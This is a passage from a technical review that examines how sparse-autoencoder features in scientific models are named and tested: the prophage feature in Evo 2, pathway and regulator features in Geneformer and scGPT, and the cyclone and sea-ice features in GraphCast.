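A well-studied strain of *E. coli* provides more independent evidence, because its prophages are annotated in a different database, RefSeq. The feature fires on these prophages, including CPZ-55, which has decayed. The published whole-genome plot makes the feature look somewhat cleaner than it is, because the researchers set its value to zero wherever it fired on a single base but on neither neighbour.

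The feature also fires on the spacers in a CRISPR array in the same genome. This may be because Evo 2 memorised phage genomes during training and the feature picks out pieces of them. But the feature also fires just after the array's last repeat, where another spacer would go, so Brixi and colleagues edited the array in three ways to see what the firing depended on.

The table compares the results with those expected under each of three rival names. "Foreign-looking DNA" here means any sequence that looks out of place in its genome.

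| Input | "Phage-derived DNA" | "Foreign-looking DNA" | "Gap between repeats" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated prophage | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| Natural array, on the spacers | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Spacers scrambled, repeats natural | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| Each repeat replaced by a different scrambled sequence | fires | fires | silent | pattern disappears |
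| Every repeat replaced by the same scrambled sequence | fires | fires | fires once the repetition is detectable | fires, but not on the first two spacers |

Within the array, "gap between repeats" is the best description of the feature. The feature still responds to scrambled spacers, so it doesn't need phage DNA there. It stops responding to natural spacers when nothing around them repeats, so phage DNA isn't enough either. "Foreign-looking DNA" also doesn't fit the fourth row, because scrambling the repeats should make the region look more foreign.

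The last row is consistent with a model that reads DNA in one direction. Such a model cannot identify an invented sequence as a repeat until it recurs, so it has little to detect at the first spacers. Natural repeats can activate the feature from the start, perhaps because the training data contains similar ones.

But "gap between repeats" cannot explain why the feature fires on prophages, which have no such structure. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phage sequences and has not simply memorised those sequences. On this account, the feature stands for phage DNA, and the repeats suggest that phage DNA comes next, just as "Dear" at the start of a letter suggests that the next word is a name, even an unfamiliar one.

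Another possibility is that the SAE has combined two unrelated signals in one dictionary entry. The accurate name would then be "prophage or gap between repeats", and the feature would not be evidence that Evo 2 connects the two. The scrambling tests fit both accounts equally well, but steering might distinguish between them. If the feature represents phage DNA, increasing its activation in an ordinary stretch of the genome should make phage-like sequence more likely in the output. Goodfire reports early signs of success in steering Evo 2 towards new protein structures, but says this is considerably harder than steering a language model.

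The point about memorisation is also established only for spacers. The edits did not alter the prophages, and phage genomes made up 2–3% of Evo 2's training data. In the later stage of training, each phage genome began with a tag giving its taxonomic classification. The feature could therefore depend on familiar phage genes when it fires on a prophage. A prophage with no close relatives in the training data would be a better test. Repeating the edits on other arrays would also help, since all three edits were made to the same array.

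### A test on 80 genomes

Because the SAE is public, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*, other groups can test the same feature. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran it on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, using published annotations of 386 prophages. The feature fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it had a noisy background signal or fired only sporadically, outside the prophages.

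They summarised the results with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance and −1 for predictions that are always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect "prophage" predictions. TN and FN are the numbers of correct and incorrect "not prophage" predictions.

Suppose a genome has 1,000 segments, 50 of them in prophages, and a method reports 50 segments, of which 35 are right. Then TP is 35, FP and FN are both 15, and TN is 935. The MCC is (35 × 935 − 15 × 15) ÷ (50 × 950), or about 0.68. The method classifies 97% of the segments correctly, but a method that never reported a prophage would still classify 95% correctly.

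The feature's average MCC was 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity, using labelled phage and bacterial DNA, averaged 0.680. The best conventional tool, geNomad, scored 0.794. Brixi and colleagues had used geNomad's annotations to find the feature.

The one feature did nearly as well as the classifier, even though the classifier learned from labelled examples and could combine thousands of numbers. This supports the name. An average of 0.636 is less reassuring for someone studying a particular bacterium, because the feature works well in some genomes and is of little use in others.

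Both Evo 2 scores also depend on a filter that rescales the values within each genome, smooths them along the chromosome, merges neighbouring hits and discards short ones. Lindsey and colleagues searched for the best filter settings for each model. The filter raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680, and it probably helped the feature too. Without the filter, the feature's values are therefore likely to give more false alarms than its score of 0.636 implies.

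Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons why the feature works unevenly. Evo 2's training data may include too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or the model may represent prophages with several features, of which f/19746 is only one. If the second explanation is right, calling f/19746 "the prophage feature" is misleading even where the feature is accurate.

The SAE could also be the cause. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2 features on annotations of the human genome and found that they matched better when the SAE's training data included several species and longer stretches of DNA. SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activity in 42 of the 55 tests. In 26 of them, the F1 was above 0.7. So an SAE can recover many biological concepts from Evo 2, but how well it does so depends partly on the data used to train the SAE.

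### Mobile DNA that is not viral

The people who found f/19746 have described it in several ways. The preprint presents it as an example of how Evo 2 represents "mobile genetic elements", meaning DNA that can move within or between genomes, and labels it "phage-associated" in a figure. Goodfire lists "viral derived sequences" among the things the model has learned to identify. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the version published in *Nature* (2026), uses more careful wording in its abstract, which describes Evo 2 as learning "representations associated with" prophages and other biological features.

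"Prophage" and "mobile genetic element" lead to different predictions because bacteria contain a lot of mobile DNA that is not viral. An *integrative conjugative element* can cut itself out of the chromosome, pass into another bacterium and insert itself there. A *genomic island* is a block of genes that a bacterium has acquired from elsewhere. These elements often share prophages' insertion machinery, including enzymes called integrases, but they don't normally carry the genes for a phage's head and tail.

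This makes them good hard negatives for "prophage", since the feature should fire on them if it represents mobile genetic elements in general, but not if it represents only prophages. Decayed prophages are harder to use, because a remnant with two phage genes may or may not count as a prophage.

Some evidence favours the broader name. In the three places outside annotated phage regions where f/19746 was highest, Brixi and colleagues found genes for integrases and for invertases, which flip stretches of DNA. They describe these genes as associated with prophages. The regions may well be prophages that geNomad missed, an inference similar to Simon and Zou's about unannotated proteins. But an integrase could equally belong to another kind of mobile element.

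Lindsey and colleagues checked how often such an inference is right. They pooled the predictions of seventeen models, found 305 unannotated regions that at least two of the models had predicted to be prophages, and examined the genes in each region by hand.

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island or integrative conjugative element | 47 |
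| Unlikely to be phage | 31 |

Only 22 of the regions (7%) were likely prophages. They show that the annotations are incomplete and that the published scores are probably a little too low. Most of the other regions appear to be mobile elements or remnants that resemble prophages. The review covered all the models together, so it does not give a rate for f/19746, but it does show that treating an unexplained firing as a new prophage would usually be a mistake.

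Hard negatives also help explain why the Evo 2 classifier did so much worse on whole genomes than in an easier test. In that test, half the segments were phage DNA and half came from bacterial genomes without detectable phage sequences. The classifier's MCC was 0.944, compared with 0.439 on whole genomes before filtering. Some of this drop occurs because prophages are rare, which lowers the MCC even if the error rates stay the same. But the share of bacterial segments that it misclassified as phage also rose, from 4.4% to 12.5%.

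A cruder alternative name is "DNA with an unusual composition", since phages often differ from their hosts in how much of each base they contain. Lindsey and colleagues tested this for the classifier by shuffling the letters within each segment, which preserves the composition but destroys the order. The classifier's MCC fell to 0.012, so composition explains almost none of its success. Shuffling the letters of a prophage would be an equally simple test of f/19746.

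### Resistance features for biosecurity screening

A feature's name matters more once people act on it without looking at the sequence themselves. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack et al., 2026) examined whether Evo 2 could help find antibiotic-resistance genes in samples containing DNA from many organisms. The paper cites the prophage feature as a reason to try SAE features for this task, and it uses the same SAE.

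They averaged each feature's activation over a gene and up to 2,000 bases on either side, then compared groups of genes. Features 10921 and 30695 had higher averages for genes that give resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, than for other resistance genes. If a screening system used a feature named "macrolide resistance", someone might take its activation to mean that a sample contained bacteria these drugs could not kill, and its inactivity to mean that the sample contained none.

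The study doesn't support using the features in this way, and doesn't claim to. It selected the features and displayed them on the same data, so it calls them "candidate associations". With 32,768 features to choose from, some or all of the difference could be due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, the two features could be named in several ways. Like many of the protein features, they might respond to only one gene family, and so miss macrolide resistance that works in another way. They might also respond to DNA next to the gene, but this is less likely because both were more active on simulated short fragments taken from the genes alone. However, the SAE reproduced Evo 2's activity poorly on these fragments, with an error about a quarter of what it would have been if the SAE had returned only zeros.

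Guntoro and colleagues got more consistent results from probes they trained to detect resistance. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random resistance gene higher than a random other gene, which would be 0.5 for guessing. A simple linear probe reached 0.888 on genomes left out of its training, and a more flexible one reached 0.977. They note that the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on this kind of data, unlike the SAE.

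The probes' names need testing too. The researchers paired nearly every resistance gene with another gene of similar length and composition from the same genome, which rules out several simple explanations. But they excluded any comparison gene that overlapped a mobile element. Resistance genes often travel on mobile DNA, so a probe that partly detected mobile DNA would have scored better on resistance genes without producing false positives on mobile comparison genes. A stricter test would add hard negatives, which here are genes that sit on mobile elements but have nothing to do with resistance.

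There is stronger evidence for a resistance feature in a different DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer. *Decode-gLM* (2025) reports that steering with such a feature pushed the model's predictions towards a known mutation that protects bacteria from aminoglycosides, another class of antibiotics. The feature therefore affects the model's output in a way that fits its name, at least for that mutation.

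The same study found features for viral sequences, including a control element from human cytomegalovirus, although the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data. The researchers traced these features to contamination in the reference databases. The unexpected names were right because the training data, contrary to its description, contained viral sequences.

Excluding human viruses from Evo 2's training data seems to have worked, since the model predicts the sequences of eukaryotic viruses poorly. Brixi and colleagues chose f/19746 by comparing phage DNA with bacterial DNA, so if the feature did not fire on a sample, that would be no evidence that the sample was free of human viruses. Goodfire's phrase "viral derived sequences" might mislead people into thinking that the feature would also fire on a human virus. People can encounter the model's features by name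 in Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, for example, which displays them along about 100 bacterial genomes.

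## Single-cell models: features named after pathways and regulators

Evo 2 reads DNA, which is nearly the same in every cell of a body. Single-cell models read which genes one cell is using. Researchers often name the features of these models after *pathways*, groups of genes that work together on a task such as copying DNA, or after *regulators*, genes that control other genes. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) named tens of thousands of features this way and then tested some of the names.

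### What Geneformer and scGPT take in

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. Single-cell sequencing counts these copies for each gene in each of thousands of cells. Most counts are very low. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) found in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* that about two thirds of the nonzero counts in four sets of tissue samples were exactly one.

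Geneformer receives a cell as a ranked list of its active genes. The ranking divides each gene's activity by its typical level, so that genes that are highly active in every cell don't always rank first. scGPT receives up to 1,200 genes, each with a number for how active it is compared with the cell's other genes. Both models were trained on at least 30 million cells to predict hidden parts of this information from the rest.

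Both models represent each gene in a cell with its own set of numbers at each layer, so an SAE feature has a value for each gene in each cell, much as a protein feature has a value for each residue. Kendiukhov trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12. The Geneformer activity came from 2,000 cells of K562, a laboratory-grown line of leukaemia cells, and the scGPT activity from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. The resulting online atlas covers 82,525 Geneformer features and 24,527 scGPT features.

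### Names from overlapping gene lists

For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average values and compared them with five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome list the genes involved in biological processes and pathways. STRING records associations between proteins, and TRRUST lists the genes that each regulator controls. If the 20 genes include more members of a list than expected by chance, the feature can be named after that list. Biologists call this comparison an *enrichment test*.

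The test needs a *background*, the set of genes that could have appeared among the 20. Suppose the background has *N* genes, *K* of them on the list. The probability that 20 genes drawn at random include exactly *i* from the list is

C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, 20 − *i*) ÷ C(*N*, 20)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Now take an invented feature with three top genes from a pathway of 200 genes. Adding up the probabilities for three or more gives very different results for two backgrounds:

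| Background | Expected number from the pathway | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 human protein-coding genes | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 4,000 genes active in the cells studied, including all 200 in the pathway | 1 | 0.075 |

Only genes active in the cells can reach the top 20, and about one in 13 random lists of active genes would have at least three matches. Three matches look like strong evidence when compared with the whole genome, but that comparison mostly shows that these cells use the pathway. Jedryszek and Crook avoided the same problem by comparing cysteines only with other cysteines.

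Real gene sets show a similar effect. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average Gene Ontology process has 9.1 members among the 8,000 genes that one model takes as input, and 3.6 among the 1,200 that scGPT takes. The average process makes up about 0.11% of the larger set and 0.30% of the smaller one, so matches by chance are nearly three times as likely in the smaller set. Kendiukhov's description of the test doesn't specify a background. Kendiukhov corrects for the large number of comparisons, but that correction cannot make up for an unsuitable background.

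Among the Geneformer features, 52% matched at least one list, compared with 31% of the scGPT features. The matched Geneformer features averaged about eight matches each, so a single name usually leaves out several others that also passed the test.

Enrichment can also produce a much vaguer name than a person would. Claye and colleagues asked an immunologist to interpret features from scGPT and from a smaller model, scVI. The immunologist thought one scVI feature probably represented plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a specific type of immune cell, although some of its genes did not fit. The enrichment test produced the name "positive regulation of immune response" for the same feature. Claye and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which the names reflect what biologists have already studied. Of scGPT's 1,200 genes, 270 belonged to no process in the database.

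### Random directions also match pathways

Zhang and colleagues raised the most serious challenge to these names. They ran enrichment tests on random directions in scGPT, with negative values set to zero, and compared these directions with the features of SAEs they had trained on the same layers.

| Share matching a Gene Ontology or Reactome list | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 40.4% | 35.1% |
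| Random directions | 43.3% | 50.5% |

In Bau and colleagues' image network, random mixtures of neurons matched far fewer concepts than individual neurons did, but in scGPT, random mixtures matched pathways at least as often as the SAE features did. This is probably because scGPT gives related genes similar internal activity, so even a random mixture tends to pick out a group of related genes. A match with a pathway is therefore evidence that scGPT's activity reflects biology, but not that the matching feature is one of the model's own units.

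*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that about 64% of SAE features in another model, AIDO.Cell, passed an enrichment test, compared with about 34% for the model's raw activity. The result from scGPT suggests that random directions would be a harder baseline to beat than raw activity.

Zhang and colleagues also trained each SAE twice, and fewer than 5% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in the other. Their scGPT dictionaries had half as many entries as Kendiukhov's and were trained less, and they did not test SAEs on Geneformer, so the result casts doubt on the Geneformer names but does not refute them.

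Zhang and colleagues' random directions undermine one argument in the atlas. Kendiukhov compared the Geneformer features with the 50 main directions of variation in each layer and found that 99.8% were not close to any of them. He takes this as evidence that the SAEs uncovered much hidden structure. But none of the random directions was close to the main directions either, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any direction would pass this test.

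### "B cell activation" without B cells

Feature F1116 in Geneformer's first layer is named "B cell activation". B cells are the immune cells that make antibodies. The feature's listed top genes are ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1, and it matched gene lists in Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome. But the top genes came from K562 cells, which Zhang and colleagues' inventory of cell lines lists as chronic myelogenous leukaemia cells. That cancer affects the myeloid branch of blood cells, whereas B cells belong to the lymphoid branch.

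F1116 cannot have been responding to B cells becoming active, because the data contained no B cells. It may respond to a group of genes that B cells use when they become active and that other cells use for other purposes. JAK1, for example, relays signals from outside the cell in many tissues. If so, "cell signalling" might be a better name.

The name could still be right, because Geneformer learned from many cell types and may have a direction for B cell activation that K562 cells trigger only weakly, through the genes they share with B cells. Tests in other cells could distinguish the two explanations. If the name is right, F1116 should have higher values in activated B cells than in resting ones, and the difference should be smaller or absent when other cell types become active.

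Kendiukhov has already produced part of the data for this test by running immune, kidney and lung cells through Geneformer and calculating the values of the K562 features in them. Someone could use these values to check whether F1116 favours B cells, although separating active from resting B cells would need further labels.

Another puzzling name, besides that of F1116, belongs to a feature in Geneformer's last layer. It is named for promoting angiogenesis, the growth of blood vessels, though it also came from K562 cells grown in a laboratory. A cell can use some of the genes on a named list without doing what the name describes.

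### Switching off 50 named features

Kendiukhov used ablation to test whether Geneformer uses the features in a way that fits their names. The test covered 50 features from layer 11, all with many database matches. Kendiukhov set each feature to zero in 200 cells and measured the change in the model's output scores. The specificity ratio is the average change for genes on the named list divided by the average change for all other genes. A ratio of 1 means the feature affects both groups equally.

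The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The table shows four of the ten highest.

| Feature and name | Change for named genes | Change for other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2035, cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| F3692, breakdown of faulty proteins | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 |
| F4516, mitotic spindle microtubules | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 |
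| F1023, mitotic spindle microtubules | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

The highest ratios come from dividing by numbers close to zero. F1023 changes the scores of its named genes about 13 times as much as F2035 does, but its ratio is much lower because it also affects other genes. F1023 and F4516 share a name, yet removing one lowers the scores of the named genes and removing the other raises them. Anyone relying on the name alone would expect them to have the same effect.

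The test's design also partly accounts for a ratio above 1. Only 32 of the 4,608 features in a layer are active for any one gene in a cell, and setting a feature to zero where it is already zero has no direct effect. The ablation therefore acts mainly on the genes where the feature is active, and some of those genes were used to name it. A stricter test would exclude the feature's top 20 genes and measure whether removing the feature also affects the rest of the named pathway.

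In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features tested had a ratio above 2. By this measure, the features affected the genes they were named after no more than other genes. Kendiukhov cautions that the original activity levels had not been saved, so the test gave every gene the same value of 1.0. The SAE was trained on cells with realistic values, and the substitution probably made the features look less specific than they are.

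But Zhang and colleagues also gave every active gene in a cell the same value, and probes trained on scGPT's resulting activity identified cell types almost as well as before. They used a different constant and retrained the probes for the altered cells, whereas Kendiukhov did not retrain the SAE. So the substitution may still explain the poor result, but the scGPT names will have no support from ablation until someone repeats the test with real values.

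### Genes that are active together

Even a feature that affects exactly the right group of genes may not represent how those genes control one another. Two genes are *co-expressed* if they tend to be active in the same cells. One gene *regulates* another if changing the first changes the second.

Suppose a regulator R switches on genes A and B. All three are active together in some cells and inactive together in others, so each predicts the other two well. Suppressing R makes A and B less active, but suppressing A doesn't affect R or B. Observing undisturbed cells can show that the three genes are active together, but it isn't enough to show which one controls the others.

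Geneformer and scGPT learned by predicting hidden information in cells that had not been experimentally altered. Suppose a regulator R controls genes A and B. A model can predict A from B just as well as from R, so this training does little to make it distinguish a gene's regulator from other genes that are active in the same cells. If a feature's top 20 genes included A, B and other targets of R, they would match R's list in TRRUST, a database of regulators and their targets, and a researcher might name the feature after R. The name "genes that are active in the same cells as R" would also fit those 20 genes.

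Genes can also appear co-expressed because of how researchers measured them. Sequencing captures more RNA from some cells than from others, and the more it captures, the more genes appear active. Zhang and colleagues found that such differences accounted for about 17% of the variation in scGPT's summaries of cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* also reports both technical and biological signals in SAE features from Geneformer, scGPT and a third model. A feature named after a pathway could therefore respond partly to how well the experiment measured the cell.

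Claye and colleagues test which genes drive a feature. They take a cell that activates the feature and the most similar cell that doesn't, then copy gene values from the second cell into the first, one at a time. A gene counts as a driver if replacing its value lowers the feature's activation. This rules out genes that merely accompany the drivers, but it doesn't show which genes regulate each other in a living cell, because it only measures what influences the feature inside the model.

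### Knocking down 48 regulators

To test for regulation, Kendiukhov used an existing dataset in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time in K562 cells, a procedure called a *knockdown*. The test covered 100 genes, 48 of them regulators listed in TRRUST, with 20 cells per gene. If a feature represents a regulator's control over its targets, suppressing the regulator should change the feature, and the feature's top genes should include those targets.

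Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature in layer 11. But only three of the 48 regulators (6.2%) changed a feature whose top genes matched that regulator's known targets. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

One explanation was that data from a single cell line was too uniform to train the SAE well. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best of the four layers tested, five of the 48 regulators passed. None of these had passed before, and the original three now failed. If each regulator had a 5% chance of passing by accident, two or three of the 48 would be expected to pass, so even the few successes may not be real.

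The figure of 92 also needs a control. Each cell supplies about 2,000 values of a feature, one per gene, and these values are not independent. Any 20 cells might therefore differ detectably from the average, though the study did ignore small changes. Running the same test on groups of 20 undisturbed cells would show how often a feature appears to change without any suppression.

### Is the list of targets to blame?

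Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself, which has learned which genes go together but very little about which genes control others. The main objection is that TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relationships between regulators and targets, which the study acknowledges. A correct response could count as a failure, as with the gaps in Swiss-Prot. Regulators also control different genes in different cell types, so some listed targets may not apply to K562. Retraining the SAE could not resolve either problem, because both versions of the test used the same list.

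Testing against TRRUST can also overstate a model's performance. Some regulators and targets appear in the database many times, and Zhang and colleagues found that counting these appearances alone separated listed pairs from unlisted ones almost perfectly. A method that favours well-studied genes can therefore score well without detecting any relationship between the two genes in a pair.

A companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), avoids the list by using the measured effects of knockdowns. It tests whether Geneformer's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on one gene when processing another, can predict which genes change after a knockdown. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a gene that changed above one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

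| Method | K562 | RPE1 (cells from the retina) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the gene varies between cells | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than simple correlation. It did better in RPE1 cells, so the model's weights can contain information that correlation does not capture. But the best predictor in both was how much a gene varies from cell to cell, a measure that does not depend on which gene the experimenters suppressed. In K562 cells, adding attention to simple statistics of this kind did not improve the predictions.

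These results support Kendiukhov's conclusion without relying on TRRUST, but they concern attention weights rather than SAE features. They also measure more than direct regulation, since suppressing one gene can affect a second, which then affects a third.

A control would help show how much of the 6.2% is due to the list. For each of the 48 regulators, someone could take the 20 genes whose measured activity changed most after the knockdown and compare them with the regulator's targets in TRRUST. If the two sets rarely matched, even a model that predicted every knockdown perfectly would fail the test. If they matched for most regulators, the problem would be in Geneformer or in the features the SAE extracted from it.

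## GraphCast: features named "tropical cyclone" and "sea ice"

A weather model produces maps of wind, pressure and temperature, and physical laws link these quantities in real weather. An experimenter who changes a feature inside the model can therefore check whether the altered forecast is still physically possible. MacMillan and Ouellette did this for a GraphCast feature that they named after tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. They also named features after sea ice and rain forests, but had less evidence for those names.

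### What GraphCast computes

Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. For longer forecasts, it repeats this step with its own predictions as input. According to *GraphCast* (2022), the model can forecast ten days of global weather in under a minute, and it beats the best conventional systems of its kind on 90% of 1,380 targets. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a *reanalysis* that combines past observations with a physical model to estimate past weather everywhere on Earth.

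GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, or *nodes*. The model's designers built the mesh from a solid with 20 triangular faces by repeatedly dividing each triangle into four. Nodes from the early stages keep their long connections, so they exchange information with more distant places than other nodes. Each node holds 512 numbers, which 16 layers update in turn.

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on four ERA5 snapshots a day from 1979 to 2019 and recorded 2.39 billion sets of these numbers at each layer. They trained their SAEs on layer 8, in the middle of the model.

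Their point that researchers dispute what counts as a feature of a flow also applies to the labels. *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers* (Radke, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) describes ClimateNet, a dataset in which experts outlined storms on maps of simulated weather. It has 459 sets of outlines for 219 maps, and sets for the same map sometimes differ greatly, so no feature could match all the experts at once.

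### Sea ice or season

MacMillan and Ouellette sorted the features by how they vary over time, then looked closely at those with a strong daily or yearly cycle. Two of the yearly features, 1710 in the Arctic and 1437 in the Antarctic, rose and fell with the extent of sea ice in records from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest it infers the ice from other variables.

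A "sea ice" feature is plausible, because winter air is usually much colder over ice than over open water, and GraphCast receives the temperature near the surface. But the feature's match with sea ice is weak evidence for the name because of how the features were chosen. Sea ice grows every winter and shrinks every summer, so almost any polar feature with a strong yearly cycle will roughly follow it, and "polar winter" is another possible name.

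Much of the evidence for the name "sea ice" is that the feature has a fixed region and a yearly cycle, but an untrained network can also produce features like this. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, and its features also showed daily and yearly cycles, which come from the weather data. Most of the features they inspected were active in particular regions of the globe. The trained model's features looked more like weather patterns, but MacMillan and Ouellette compared only the 20 most active features from each network, and did so by eye.

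To test "polar winter", someone could subtract each feature's average yearly cycle and check whether the remainder tracks years with unusually little or extensive ice. A feature that stands only for the season should show no such relation. "Freezing air over the sea" is harder to rule out, since years with little ice also tend to be warm. Patches of open water under very cold air, just beyond the ice edge, would be good hard negatives. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they show only a correlation.

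Feature 356 is active over the Amazon, Indonesia and Africa during each region's daytime. It is described as a rain-forest feature, but "warm, humid land in daylight" would also fit the maps.

### Features that stay on the mesh

Some features follow GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call them "grid-locked" and describe them as spurious. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same SAE and tested for such features by shifting the input weather around the globe by angles from 45 to 270 degrees. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, and a grid-locked one should stay at the same nodes. The score for each angle is

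(correlation with the old values at the same nodes) − (correlation with the old values at the shifted positions)

Six features scored at least 0.5 at all five angles.

Gu and Last then set grid-locked features to zero during 48-hour forecasts from six starting dates. Removing one raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a common measure of forecast quality, by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Many other grid-locked features had smaller effects. Removing a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land added almost no error. The comparison features matched the grid-locked ones in coverage and connections but not necessarily in the size of their values, so some of the difference could come from disturbing the model more. A feature can apparently affect the forecast substantially without representing any kind of weather.

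### The cyclone feature and the arithmetic of rare storms

To find a feature for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette trained their single-feature probes on crowdsourced outlines for 2019 to 2021. The best probe, on feature 3243, had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best probe on a single neuron.

There are about 10,000 storm-free points for every storm point, and both scores need to be interpreted with that ratio in mind. The table shows how a feature that fires on 90% of storm points would score at different false-alarm rates.

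| Share of storm-free points on which it fires | False alarms per storm point | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the third row, there are 0.9 correct firings and one false alarm for each storm point, so precision is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.47. The feature does not fire on 99.99% of storm-free points, yet more than half of its firings are wrong. By this standard, 0.48 is a good score. Radke and colleagues studied networks trained specifically to outline storms. One network had an intersection over union of 0.377 for cyclones on its own training data, which is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.55, though the dataset was different.

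The same arithmetic makes the neuron look better. MacMillan and Ouellette call its score essentially that of a random predictor, but a neuron that fired everywhere would have an F1 of only 0.0002. One that fired on 90% of storm points and about 2% of the others would score 0.01 and be quite informative. Training gave storm and storm-free points equal total weight, so it did little to discourage a false-alarm rate of 2%. Feature 3243 is clearly better than any neuron, but the gap between 0.48 and 0.01 makes the neurons seem less informative than they are.

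A low precision doesn't show what the false alarms are, either. The ratio of 10,000 to one means that an average map has only about four storm nodes. If these form one compact group, they have about ten neighbours, and a feature that fired on all four nodes and half of the neighbours would have a precision of 0.44, even though it fired only on or next to a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette also counted nodes only partly covered by an outline as storm-free, which adds false alarms at the edges. F1 penalises all false alarms equally, although firing on a winter storm would be much stronger evidence against the name "tropical cyclone" than firing on the edge of a hurricane.

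### Five dictionaries, five cyclone features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, using newly trained SAEs and 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In their main dictionary, feature 613 had a median F1 of 0.512, compared with 0.203 for the next best feature. So the original result did not depend on one training run.

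However, across five dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point, the best score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and the lead over the second-best feature fell as low as 0.027. When the lead is that small, there is little reason to call one feature "the" cyclone feature. Feature numbers also identify features only within a single dictionary. Feature 1710 is a sea-ice feature in the original SAE and the second-best match for cyclones in Liu and colleagues' main SAE.

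MacMillan and Ouellette got their best cyclone scores with dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 entries. They suggest that larger dictionaries may split cyclones among several features, perhaps one for Atlantic hurricanes and another for Pacific typhoons.

Liu and colleagues also tracked feature 613 through Hurricane Dorian in 2019. While the storm was developing, the feature was weak and covered only part of it. The F1 reached 0.846 at Dorian's height and fell as the storm weakened. "Mature tropical cyclone" would describe this behaviour better than "tropical cyclone".

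Even the time that the name "tropical cyclone" refers to is uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared the best feature at each layer with the cyclone's present position and its position six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, they matched the later position better, so a feature in the middle of GraphCast may partly represent where the cyclone is about to be.

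### Making Hurricane Ida stronger and weaker

MacMillan and Ouellette next tested whether feature 3243 affects the forecast. They started GraphCast on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida was rapidly intensifying, and ran it for 40 steps, or ten days. At every step, they multiplied the feature by 1 + γ, with γ set to −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. They didn't change the part of the model's activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors wouldn't affect the forecast.

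The higher they set γ, the stronger the winds became and the lower the pressure at the storm's centre. At 0.5, the storm grew out of control and became physically unrealistic. At every other setting, it kept roughly to its path and died away after reaching land. They report that every cyclone they tested responded similarly.

They then checked the altered forecasts against physical laws. Air must not appear or disappear, and the pressure at each height should support the weight of the air above. Around the eye of a hurricane, the forces on the air should also roughly balance:

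*g* × (∂*Z*/∂*r*) = *v*²/*r* + *f v*

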